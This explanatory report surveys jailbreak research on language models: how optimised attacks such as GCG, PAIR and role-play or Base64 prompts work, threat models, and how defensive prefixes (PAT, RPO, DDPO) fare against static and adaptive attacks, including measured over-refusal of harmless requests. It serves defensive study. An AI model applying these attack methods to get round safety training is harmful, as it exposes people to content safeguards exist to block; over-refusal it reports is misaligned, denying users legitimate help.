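# Can Refusal Defences Withstand Optimised Jailbreaks? Defensive Prefixes, Adversarial Training and the Evidence Needed

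## What are refusal defences and optimised jailbreaks?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers who offer one to the public train it to decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. An optimised jailbreak comes from an automated search in which a program tries a text, measures how close the model came to complying, alters the text and tries again, sometimes hundreds of thousands of times. A refusal defence is any measure meant to make the model decline harmful requests, whether by training, added text or filters. Most of the dispute about refusal defences is over whether they still work against optimised jailbreaks.

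### Refusal is a matter of probability

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *LABOR-LLM* (2024). *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists larger vocabularies for two later models, with 128,256 tokens for Llama 3 and 200,019 for GPT-4o.

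Given the tokens so far, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

In safety training, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the parameters that determine its behaviour) so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal become very probable and those that begin a compliant answer become very improbable. A compliant answer remains possible because the usual architecture gives no token a probability of exactly zero.

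Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often safety-trained models still comply with harmful requests when nobody uses a jailbreak. They put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6% of requests and Olmo-3-7B on 0.3%. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9%. Some of these may be mistakes by the judge (the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful compliance), since one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough to count a request. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence about what a model can produce.

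A harmful answer with a probability of one in a million will still turn up about once a day on a service that receives a million such queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and they found that the highest values in a set of queries grow predictably with the size of the set. Angell and colleagues also found that even innocent rewording of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an attacker who rewords it deliberately should be able to shift that probability further.

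Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) make a theoretical argument to the same effect in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one with weight $1-\alpha$. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the ill-behaved component raises that component's share, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose each such sentence multiplies the odds by ten. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, six sentences bring the odds to even, and if safety training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs three more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that, as long as $\alpha$ is above zero and the two components stay distinguishable, some prompt exists that makes the model behave like the ill-behaved component. However, real models may not split so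 neatly, and the proof does not show how hard such a prompt is to find.

### What the attacker minimises

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt $P$ such that $\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G)$ is true, where $G$ is the harmful goal. This is the right definition of success, but it is a poor guide for a search because nearly every candidate prompt fails, and a true-or-false result doesn't show which one came closest.

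Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a graded objective in its place, and most of the work on optimised jailbreaks descends from theirs. The attacker fixes a compliant opening $y$, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request, and looks for the input $x$ that makes this opening most probable:

$$\min_x \; -\log p(y \mid x)$$

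The attacker controls only part of $x$, typically a string after the request, and searches for a version of it that minimises the loss. Suppose the opening is eight tokens long. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the whole opening has a probability of one in a hundred million and the loss is about 18.4 (using natural logarithms). If the search raises each token's probability to 0.9, the opening has a probability of 0.43 and the loss is about 0.84. The loss falls with every small increase in the opening's probability, which gives the search the feedback it needs.

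Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the answer for two reasons. A harmful request has many possible answers, so targeting one exact text would miss others the model is more likely to produce. A generic opening also lets one attack text work for many requests. They rely on the observation that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The opening restates the request because an attack text could get a bare "sure" by cancelling the original question and asking for a joke instead.

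The loss is only a proxy for compliance. A model may begin by agreeing and then write something useless, or begin by refusing and comply two sentences later. The search can also overfit to the models used in the optimisation. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, an attack text's success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the models used in the optimisation did not rise again.

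### The size of the search

Suppose the attacker may choose 20 tokens from Llama-2's vocabulary. The number of possible strings is

$$32{,}000^{20} = 10^{20 \times 4.505} \approx 10^{90}$$

With GPT-4o's vocabulary, there are about $10^{106}$ possible 20-token strings. Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens and ran their search for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, so they evaluated 256,000 strings, a tiny fraction of the $10^{90}$ possible with the smaller vocabulary they searched. Blind guessing with that many tries would be hopeless. The search works because feedback from the model guides it, and presumably because many strings work.

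Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort the ways of steering into four families:

- Gradient-guided search uses derivatives of the loss to estimate which token replacements would help, then tests the likeliest ones.
- Model-written search has a second language model propose and revise candidate prompts, and keeps the ones that score best.
- Reinforcement learning goes a step further and updates the weights of the attacking model itself, with a reward for prompts that come closer to success.
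- Human red-teaming leaves the search to people, who write and revise prompts by hand.

Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to guide its search. It had close predecessors, including AutoPrompt, which differs mainly in that it picks one position in the string in advance and tries replacements only there. The difference mattered a good deal. On Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, one GCG string optimised on 25 harmful requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, against 35% for AutoPrompt. Those results are from 2023, and the model is now long out of date. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), reports that attacks have since moved largely from odd-looking strings of tokens to whole prompts in ordinary language, which need only the public interface. Nasr and colleagues likewise call gradient methods still unreliable on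 language models and recommend searching in text directly.

### The main kinds of defence

A developer can intervene at several points between the user's words and the model's answer.

A defensive prefix is a short fixed text that the developer adds to every prompt to strengthen refusal. This report uses the term even when the text comes after the user's words. Of the defences, it takes the least compute. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) optimises a prefix that is only 15 tokens long, so it adds almost nothing to the compute needed for an answer.

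Training changes the model's weights instead. Ordinary safety training shows the model harmful requests and good refusals. Adversarial training generates attacks against the model during training and trains on those, so the model is optimised to resist attacks that are optimised to break it. The drawback of all such methods, as Xu and colleagues point out, is that the developer has to pay for computation and data again for every model.

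Filters don't change the model itself. An input filter screens the prompt before the model sees it, and an output filter screens the answer before the user does. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, described filtering as the most widely used defence in production at the time. They also noted that a jailbroken model can help the user get past an output filter by writing its answer in code, so they favour combining filters with defences inside the model. Xu and colleagues add another kind of defence, which intervenes while the model is choosing its tokens, for instance by making safer continuations more likely.

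### What the attacker knows and can do

A defence is strong or weak only relative to a threat model, so any claim about its strength needs to include one. A threat model states what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they can use.

With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, as anyone who downloads an open model can. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read answers, as an ordinary customer does. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) defines grey-box access as seeing some internal signal, such as token probabilities, without having the weights or gradients. Usage varies, however. Nasr and colleagues call this "black-box with logits", while Mo and colleagues use "grey-box robustness" to mean robustness when key parts of the defence are hidden from the attacker, an assumption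 that favours the defender much more.

An attacker without white-box access can also optimise a text on an open model and try it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues did this with texts optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models from 2023. The results varied widely between targets. With several texts to choose from, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on 2.1% of requests to Claude 2.

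Nasr and colleagues argue that a test should give the attacker plenty of computation and full knowledge of the design, as cryptographers have long done. In their view, a defence is not meaningfully secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

The distinction between static and adaptive attacks causes the most trouble in practice. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence. In a comparison in Mo and colleagues' paper, a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, cut the success rate of GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model from 92% to 0%. A developer who had tested only GCG would have reported a perfect defence. But the same filter left the success rate of PAIR unchanged at 79%. PAIR had not adapted to the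 filter, but its prompts passed because a second language model writes them in ordinary prose. Chao and colleagues note that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

### How researchers count success

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. For $N$ attempts it is

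$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to the attack text $x_i$, $y_i$ is here the harmful behaviour the attacker wanted (no longer the opening phrase), and $c$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The formula looks harmless, but quite a lot hides in its parts. Judges make errors, some far more than others. The length of the answer matters as well: Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model may generate could change the ASR by up to 30% under the simple word-matching judges of earlier work, and they fixed it at 512.

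Attack success also depends on whether the attacker gets one attempt or several. At-least-one ASR is the share of requests for which at least one attack in a set succeeds. Against GPT-4, the best of Zou and colleagues' four attack texts worked on 34.5% of 388 requests, while at least one of the four worked on 46.9%. The second figure better reflects the risk because a real attacker can keep trying.

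A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a low ASR means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and it tends to affect those that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. *XSTest* (2023), an early test suite for over-refusal, attributes it to models reacting too strongly to certain words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names it as a possible side effect of stronger safety training.

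Three sets of test requests recur in this literature:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built, has 500 harmful instructions and a further 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic as a check for over-refusal.
- HarmBench has 400 text behaviours, plus 110 that involve images.

The benchmarks overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so a defence tuned on one benchmark may be tested on some of the same requests in another.

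## How is a defensive prefix made?

The simplest defensive prefix is a sentence or two that the developer writes by hand. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put a reminder before and after the user's query, each telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. They took the idea partly from psychology, where self-reminders help people keep to a task, and partly from jailbreaks, many of which get the model to enter a special "mode". If a user can set the model's mode, they reasoned, a developer should be able to set one first. The reminders helped least on Vicuna, whose makers had put little emphasis on safety training. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder only works if the model has had some safety training.

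Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, give the model examples of refusal instead of an instruction. The developer places $k$ harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, in front of the user's query. The refusals are easy to get, since the developer can put the same requests to the model without any jailbreak and keep its answers. One or two examples were enough in their experiments, and they explain this with a mixture model like that of Wolf and colleagues. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the harmful component, $\Delta$ a measure of how distinct the two components are, and $\epsilon$ the extra risk the developer will tolerate. Then it is enough to have

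$$k \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

For an attacker who uses examples of compliance, the middle term becomes $\ln(1/\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\Delta$ is 2.3 (so each example shifts the odds about tenfold), two examples are enough for the developer and eight for the attacker. However, the theorem treats the two cases separately and doesn't cover a prompt in which the attacker's examples follow the developer's.

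### Soft prompts

A model first turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). To make a soft prompt, the developer adjusts some of these vectors directly, without changing the model's weights. The adjusted vectors don't have to match any real token.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, first asked why hand-written safety prompts work. They had GPT-3.5 write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recycling. They then compared the vectors that eight open models compute at the last token of each question. The vectors for harmful and harmless questions were already separate without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups towards refusal but did not noticeably sharpen the separation. With Llama-2's official safety prompt, the share of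 harmless questions that drew a refusal from Llama-2 in 20 sampled answers rose from 4% to 21%.

Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), trains a soft prompt to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. From the same questions they fit a score $f_r$ that rises with the model's probability of refusing. The main loss for one question is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -l \log \sigma(s) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big), \qquad s = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$$

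Here $x_\theta$ is the last-token vector with the trained prompt, $x_0$ is the same vector with the hand-written prompt that training started from, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The label $l$ is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one. At the start, $s$ is zero and every question has a loss of 0.69. If training raises the score by 3, the loss falls to 0.05 for a harmful question but rises to 3.05 for a harmless one, so a prompt that pushes every question towards refusal does badly. A second term keeps harmful and harmless questions distinguishable, and a third limits changes to the rest of the vector. Without the third term, the model's ordinary answers got much worse.

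The soft prompt vectors barely moved in training. When Zheng and colleagues matched them to the nearest real tokens, 18 of their 24 trained prompts turned back into their starting text. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) describes a related method with two soft prompts, one trained to make the model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply. Only someone who runs the model can insert soft prompts, so customers who build products on a closed model can't use them, because they can send it only text.

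### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Mo and colleagues build their prefix from real tokens, so a developer can attach it to any model. Their method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), applies adversarial training to the prefix instead of the model's weights.

Each harmful training prompt has three parts: a 15-token prefix $d$, a harmful request $g$ and a 20-token attack string $a$. The same prefix and the same attack string have to serve for all the requests. There are also harmless questions $b$, which the model sees with the prefix but without the attack string. The program updates the attack string and the prefix in turn:

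$$a^\star = \arg\min_a \; -\log p(y_{\text{comply}} \mid d, g, a)$$

$$d^\star = \arg\min_d \; \Big[ -\alpha \log p(y_{\text{help}} \mid d, b) \; - \; (1-\alpha) \log p(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid d, g, a) \Big]$$

The first line is Zou and colleagues' objective with a defensive prefix added to the prompt. In the second, $y_{\text{refuse}}$ is a refusal and $y_{\text{help}}$ is a normal answer to the harmless question. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much usefulness counts relative to refusal.

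Two prefixes with invented losses illustrate the effect of $\alpha$. The first has a refusal loss of 0.2 and a loss of 1.5 on harmless questions, and the second has 0.6 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the totals are 0.46 and 0.66, so the program selects the first prefix, which refuses more reliably. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they are 0.85 and 0.75, so it selects the second, which does less damage to ordinary answers. Mo and colleagues also found in practice that a smaller $\alpha$ made attacks less successful and the model less useful. They do not state which value they used for their main results.

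One round of training goes as follows:

1. For each position in the attack string, the program uses gradients to estimate how every possible replacement token would change the attack's loss, and shortlists the 256 most promising.
2. It builds 512 new versions of the string, each with a token from the shortlist at a randomly chosen position.
3. It computes the true loss of each version, summed over the harmful requests, and keeps the best.
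4. It does the same for the prefix, with the new attack string in place.

The attack and the defence both use GCG. The harmless questions have a smaller role than the formula suggests. In Mo and colleagues' pseudocode, the program shortlists tokens for the prefix by the refusal loss alone, and uses the harmless questions only to choose among the 512 versions.

Training tests 51,200 versions of the attack string over 100 rounds. Zou and colleagues' runs tested five times as many, against a target that did not change during the search. The attacker in PAT's training is therefore rather weak. However, it has access to the current prefix, which Mo and colleagues' threat model assumes a real attacker does not have.

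Mo and colleagues call the procedure "min-min" optimisation. They don't explain the name, but it fits the equations. In adversarial training for image classifiers there is usually a single loss, which the attacker tries to maximise and the developer tries to minimise, hence the usual name "min-max". In PAT the attacker and the developer each have a loss of their own, and both minimise. (The same paper also uses "min-max" for the version aimed at closed models, so the label is not worth much argument.)

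Having two losses makes a difference because a model can begin an answer with neither the chosen refusal nor the chosen compliant opening. Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.6, the compliant opening 0.3 and everything else 0.1. A change to the attack string that moves 0.2 from the refusal to "everything else" weakens the refusal but doesn't change the attack's loss, so the search doesn't select for it. If some of those other openings lead to harmful answers, the prefix may get no training against them.

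Mo and colleagues used a small set of training data. They took 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and obtained the refusals by giving those requests to the model without an attack. The harmless questions are 100 prompts from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search questions, and the program draws 25 of them in each round. The usefulness term should therefore discourage a prefix that makes the model refuse everything. But because ordinary search questions seldom look dangerous, the term does little to prevent refusals of harmless questions that do, such as how to kill a Python process.

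If the developer lacks the weights of the model they want to defend, the program can add up gradients and losses over several open models that split text into tokens the same way. Mo and colleagues optimised a prefix on two sizes of Vicuna and attached it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prefix is a jumble of characters instead of English, which they suspect helps it work on prompts in other languages. When they varied its length, longer prefixes brought the success of the attacks they tried close to zero, but too long a prefix could make the model less useful.

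### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, object that PAT optimises its prefix only against GCG, which may limit how well the prefix works against other attacks. Mo and colleagues answer that their prefix also reduced the success of attacks absent from its training, such as PAIR. Zhou and colleagues' own method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), gives the attacker several kinds of attack to choose from. The objective has one minimisation inside another:

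$$\min_{d} \; \mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}\Big( \underset{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(\hat{x})}{\arg\min} \; \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x}) \Big)$$

The harmful request is $\hat{x}$, and $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$ is the set of its jailbroken versions. $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ is the negative log-probability of a compliant answer, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}$ is that of a refusal. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the version of the request that makes compliance most probable, given the current defensive text $d$. In the outer part, the developer changes $d$ to make a refusal to that version more probable.

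Formally, $\mathcal{A}$ contains every modification that fits into the model's maximum prompt length. That set is too large to search, so the program uses three attacks: GCG, PAIR and a hand-written role-play prompt from a website where people shared jailbreaks. Every 50 steps, it generates a new GCG string and a new PAIR prompt for each of 25 AdvBench instructions, with the current defensive text in place. The hand-written prompt stays the same. For each instruction, the program selects the attack with the lowest $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ and trains against it until the next selection. A 500-step run includes ten selections.

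Between selections, the search works much like PAT's. The defensive text is 20 tokens long, and at each step the program shortlists 256 tokens per position, tests 64 versions of the text and keeps the one with the lowest refusal loss. Zhou and colleagues' search on Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model took a few hours on a single graphics processor. They estimate that this takes about an eighth of the computation needed to optimise a GCG attack string, because the model already tends to refuse harmful instructions and the search strengthens that tendency.

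The "worst case" in RPO is only the worst of three attacks, two of which are up to 50 steps out of date. It is taken over attacks, not over instructions. The program adds up the refusal loss over the 25 instructions, so a version of the text that does badly on one instruction can still be chosen if it improves enough on the others.

RPO's text comes after the user's words, so the prompt no longer ends with the attacker's text. This may well help, but neither Mo and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues compare placing the text before and after the user's message. With this placement, the model sometimes mentions the defensive text in its answer, mainly when the user's message is short. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the text only to longer queries, since stronger attacks tend to make prompts longer. Short jailbreaks would then get no defensive text.

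The larger difference from PAT is that RPO's loss has no term for harmless questions, and all 25 training instructions are harmful. Zhou and colleagues report that the text still caused no unnecessary refusals in their tests. They think it strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful instructions, without creating a new one.

### Worst case and average: a worked example

Suppose a developer tests two candidate prefixes against three attacks. The invented numbers below are negative logs of the probability that the model refuses, so lower is better for the developer.

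| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised token string | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Prompt rewritten by another model | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Role-play prompt | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| **Average loss** | **0.40** | **0.45** |
| **Worst loss** | **1.10** | **0.50** |

A developer would choose A for its average performance but B for its worst case. A makes the model refuse 95% of the time against each of the first two attacks, but only 33% against the role-play prompt. B's refusal rate is always below 95%, but its lowest is 61%.

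The better choice depends on the attacker. If an attacker tries each attack once and the attempts are independent, the probabilities of refusal multiply, which is the same as adding the losses. The model refuses all three attempts with a probability of 0.30 under A and 0.26 under B, so choosing by average loss gives the better prefix. If an attacker has instead found out that the role-play prompt works best and tries it three times, the model refuses every time with a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.22 under B. The argument for the worst-case rule is that people who search for jailbreaks find out what works and use it again.

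RPO starts from one text and improves it against the attack it has selected, rather than comparing finished prefixes in this way. If the current text were A, the program would select the role-play prompt (assuming that the attack most likely to get compliance is also the one the model is least likely to refuse) and spend the next 50 steps lowering its loss of 1.10. Those steps don't prevent the other two losses from rising. If the loss on the token string rose to 1.50, the program would probably select that attack next, but a run has only ten selections in which to correct such increases.

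### Making the addition depend on the input

PAT, RPO and DRO each make one fixed addition to every prompt. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, think this is why such defences struggle with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as one from a student who has "bombed" a test and wants help with an apology. When they added an RPO text to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, it answered 11.8% of such requests, compared with 90.9% without the text. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' report of no unnecessary refusals, and is a plausible result of a loss with no term for harmless questions. However, the same text did not cause such a drop on some other models.

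Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), proposed by Obidov and colleagues, tailors the defensive prefix to each prompt using information the defended model has already computed about that prompt. They decided against having a second language model write each prefix because two models would then have to process every prompt, and a second model small enough to add little computation would misinterpret the difficult ones.

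A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Obidov and colleagues first look for the layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. At each layer, they take the vector at the last token of every prompt and compute the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the harmful and harmless groups. They choose the layer with the lowest average. In the five models they tested, this layer was between 62% and 81% of the way through the stack.

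When a user sends a prompt, a small two-layer network takes the last-token vector from the chosen layer and produces a new vector. The program inserts it into a slot that the earlier layers have ignored, and the later layers treat it much like an extra token at the end of the prompt. It computes this vector once and reuses it for the whole answer, so the extra cost is small. The training loss resembles PAT's second line:

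$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{harmful}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda_{\text{benign}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term is low when the model refuses harmful prompts, and the second is low when it answers harmless ones helpfully. Training changes only the small network's weights.

DDPO is a defensive prefix only in a loose sense. It is closer to a soft prompt that the program generates anew for each user, deep inside the model, so what it adds is neither text nor fixed. Developers need access to the model's internal layers to use DDPO, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

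DDPO differs from PAT and RPO both in where it intervenes and in how it adapts. To separate the two effects, Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector for the same layer on the same data. Averaged over nine kinds of attack on Vicuna, the ASR was 47.2% with the fixed vector and 0.7% with DDPO. On Llama 3 it was 12.3% and 0.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adapting the vector to the input. Inserting five or ten vectors instead of one brought no consistent gain.

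DDPO's training set contains 50 GCG and hand-written jailbreaks, all collected in advance. Unlike PAT and RPO, DDPO doesn't generate new attacks during training. Seven of the nine kinds of attack in the tests were absent from training, which is decent evidence that the network learned more than the surface features of particular jailbreaks. But what the network adds depends on a single vector, and an attacker with the weights could compute gradients through the network as well as the model. Such an attacker could search for a wording that makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one at the chosen layer, and the network might then add a vector that makes the model more likely to help.

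## How well do defensive prefixes hold as the attacker gets stronger?

The first tests of PAT and RPO, run by their designers, used attacks that took no account of the defence. PAT looks close to perfect in those tests. Mo and colleagues ran five attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. They used GCG; PAIR; AutoDAN, which adds a term to the attacker's loss to keep the text readable; TAP, which resembles PAIR but follows several lines of attack at once; and ICA, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. PAT reduced the average ASR from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2.

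The prefix also worked on models it was not trained on. A prefix optimised on two Vicuna models cut the average success rate of the same five attacks from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4. Hand-written jailbreaks did little better. The most successful one on GPT-3.5 encodes the request in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), and its success rate fell from 32% to 2%.

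The Llama-2 results make it less clear how much the optimisation contributes. A hand-written reminder brought the average down to 1.4% there and an example of refusal to 1.2%, so PAT's 0.8% is a small improvement on defences that take minutes to write. PAT stands out only on Vicuna, where the reminder had no effect.

Mo and colleagues also judged success crudely. For GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, they counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases. The list includes "Hello" and "It seems" as well as "I'm sorry", so a harmful answer containing "Hello" counts as a refusal, and nonsense counts as a success if it contains no listed phrase. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a success, which probably makes those success rates too low. The attacks were modest in size too, with GCG testing no more strings than it had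 in PAT's training and PAIR having five rounds of revision.

RPO's results vary much more from test to test. On JailbreakBench, Zhou and colleagues report that it cut PAIR's success on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%, and GCG's to zero on all six models they tried. (A few examples of refusal cut PAIR's success on GPT-4 to 10%, and with 100 requests in the benchmark, chance could easily explain the four-point difference from RPO.) But hand-written role-play prompts still worked on 70% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, compared with 79% without RPO, even though RPO's training included a prompt of this kind.

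Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's lack of safety training, but the way they trained the text may also have contributed. They optimised it on Llama-2, where the role-play prompts had a 0% success rate before any defence, so the program would rarely have selected such a prompt as the worst of its three attacks. A simpler defence, which rephrases the user's message before it reaches the model, cut these prompts' success rate on Vicuna to 15%.

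On HarmBench, the same defensive text was far less effective. The average attack success rate over six attacks fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna, from 9.7% to 3.2% on Llama-2, from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Most of the improvement on GPT-4 came from GCG, whose success rate fell from 22.3% to 9.0%. The average over the other five attacks fell from 18.6% to 17.0%.

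RPO cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6% in one benchmark, but only from 33.8% to 31.2% in HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on HarmBench to unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar kinds of request, such as those that infringe copyright. RPO trained against PAIR, so unfamiliar attacks can't explain this result. The unfamiliar requests may explain it, and so may the different judges the two benchmarks use. The 6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well RPO protects GPT-4 in general.

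### The cost in usefulness

Both papers measure usefulness with MT-Bench, which grades answers in short conversations out of ten, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Defence and model | MT-Bench, without → with | MMLU (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | 6.55 → 6.68 | 51.2 → 50.9 |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | 6.75 → 6.78 | 50.5 → 50.2 |
| PAT, GPT-3.5 | 8.39 → 8.06 | 64.6 → 60.8 |
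| PAT, GPT-4 | 9.32 → 8.77 | 78.8 → 77.3 |
| RPO, Vicuna-13B | 6.57 → 5.96 | 50 → 49 |
| RPO, Llama-2-7B | 6.18 → 6.05 | 46 → 46 |
| RPO, GPT-3.5 | 8.32 → 7.81 | 68 → 66 |
| RPO, GPT-4 | 9.32 → 9.20 | 85 → 85 |

Most of the losses are small. PAT lowers scores more on the two closed models than on the open models for which Mo and colleagues optimised a prefix directly. They attribute the slight gains on MT-Bench to better scores in coding and reasoning, which outweigh worse scores in subjects that need recall. The undefended Llama-2 scores differ between the two papers, so we can't tell from the table which defence lowers scores less.

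Obidov and colleagues retested both defences for comparison with their own, DDPO, and got much worse results. In their tests, undefended Llama-2 scored 50.2% on MMLU, almost the same as the 50.5% Mo and colleagues reported, but with PAT it scored 38.1%, where Mo and colleagues reported 50.2%. With RPO, Vicuna-13B's score fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, about what random guessing among four options would give. Vicuna also answered fewer harmless requests that sound alarming, 79.0% with PAT compared with 90.9% without a defence.

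The protection was also weaker. Over nine attacks on Llama-2, PAT reduced the average ASR only from 9.6% to 8.7%, while RPO reduced it to 3.5%. On OpenChat, a model with little safety training, the average was 71.2% without a defence, 69.3% with PAT and 71.4% with RPO. DRO, the soft-prompt method, did slightly better at 62.9%.

Obidov and colleagues were testing competitors to their own defence, so their results deserve some suspicion. They don't describe how they obtained the PAT and RPO texts, and a badly trained text would make a competitor look weak. Their undefended figures also seem to come from a slightly different set of prompts. They tested each defence on 230 prompts per attack, but an undefended ASR of 3.12% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 230. Differences of a point or two may therefore mean nothing. A drop of 12 or 29 points on MMLU is harder to dismiss, and it suggests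 at least that the small loss of performance in the original papers depends on details of the set-up.

### The designers attack their own defences

In a further test, Mo and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and the defence, and could optimise against both together. The table gives the ASR in percent for the four attacks they ran with and without this assumption.

| Attack | Vicuna: no defence | Vicuna: PAT, static | Vicuna: PAT, adaptive | Llama-2: no defence | Llama-2: PAT, static | Llama-2: PAT, adaptive |
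|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| TAP | 55 | 2 | 18 | 47 | 1 | 13 |
| **Average** | **74.5** | **2.3** | **24.8** | **40.8** | **1.0** | **12.3** |

On both models, the average attack success rate rose more than tenfold once the attacker could take the prefix into account. It stayed well below the undefended level, so the prefix still stopped many of these attacks. Mo and colleagues describe this as reliable robustness, but concede in their limitations section that attackers who know the defence could make it less effective.

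An attacker who can try all four attacks will have a higher success rate than the averages. On Vicuna, at least one attack would succeed on between 37% and 99% of requests, depending on how much the attacks overlap. The lower figure is the ASR for AutoDAN alone, and applies if the other attacks succeed only on requests where AutoDAN also does. The higher figure applies if no two attacks succeed on the same request. The paper doesn't report the actual figure.

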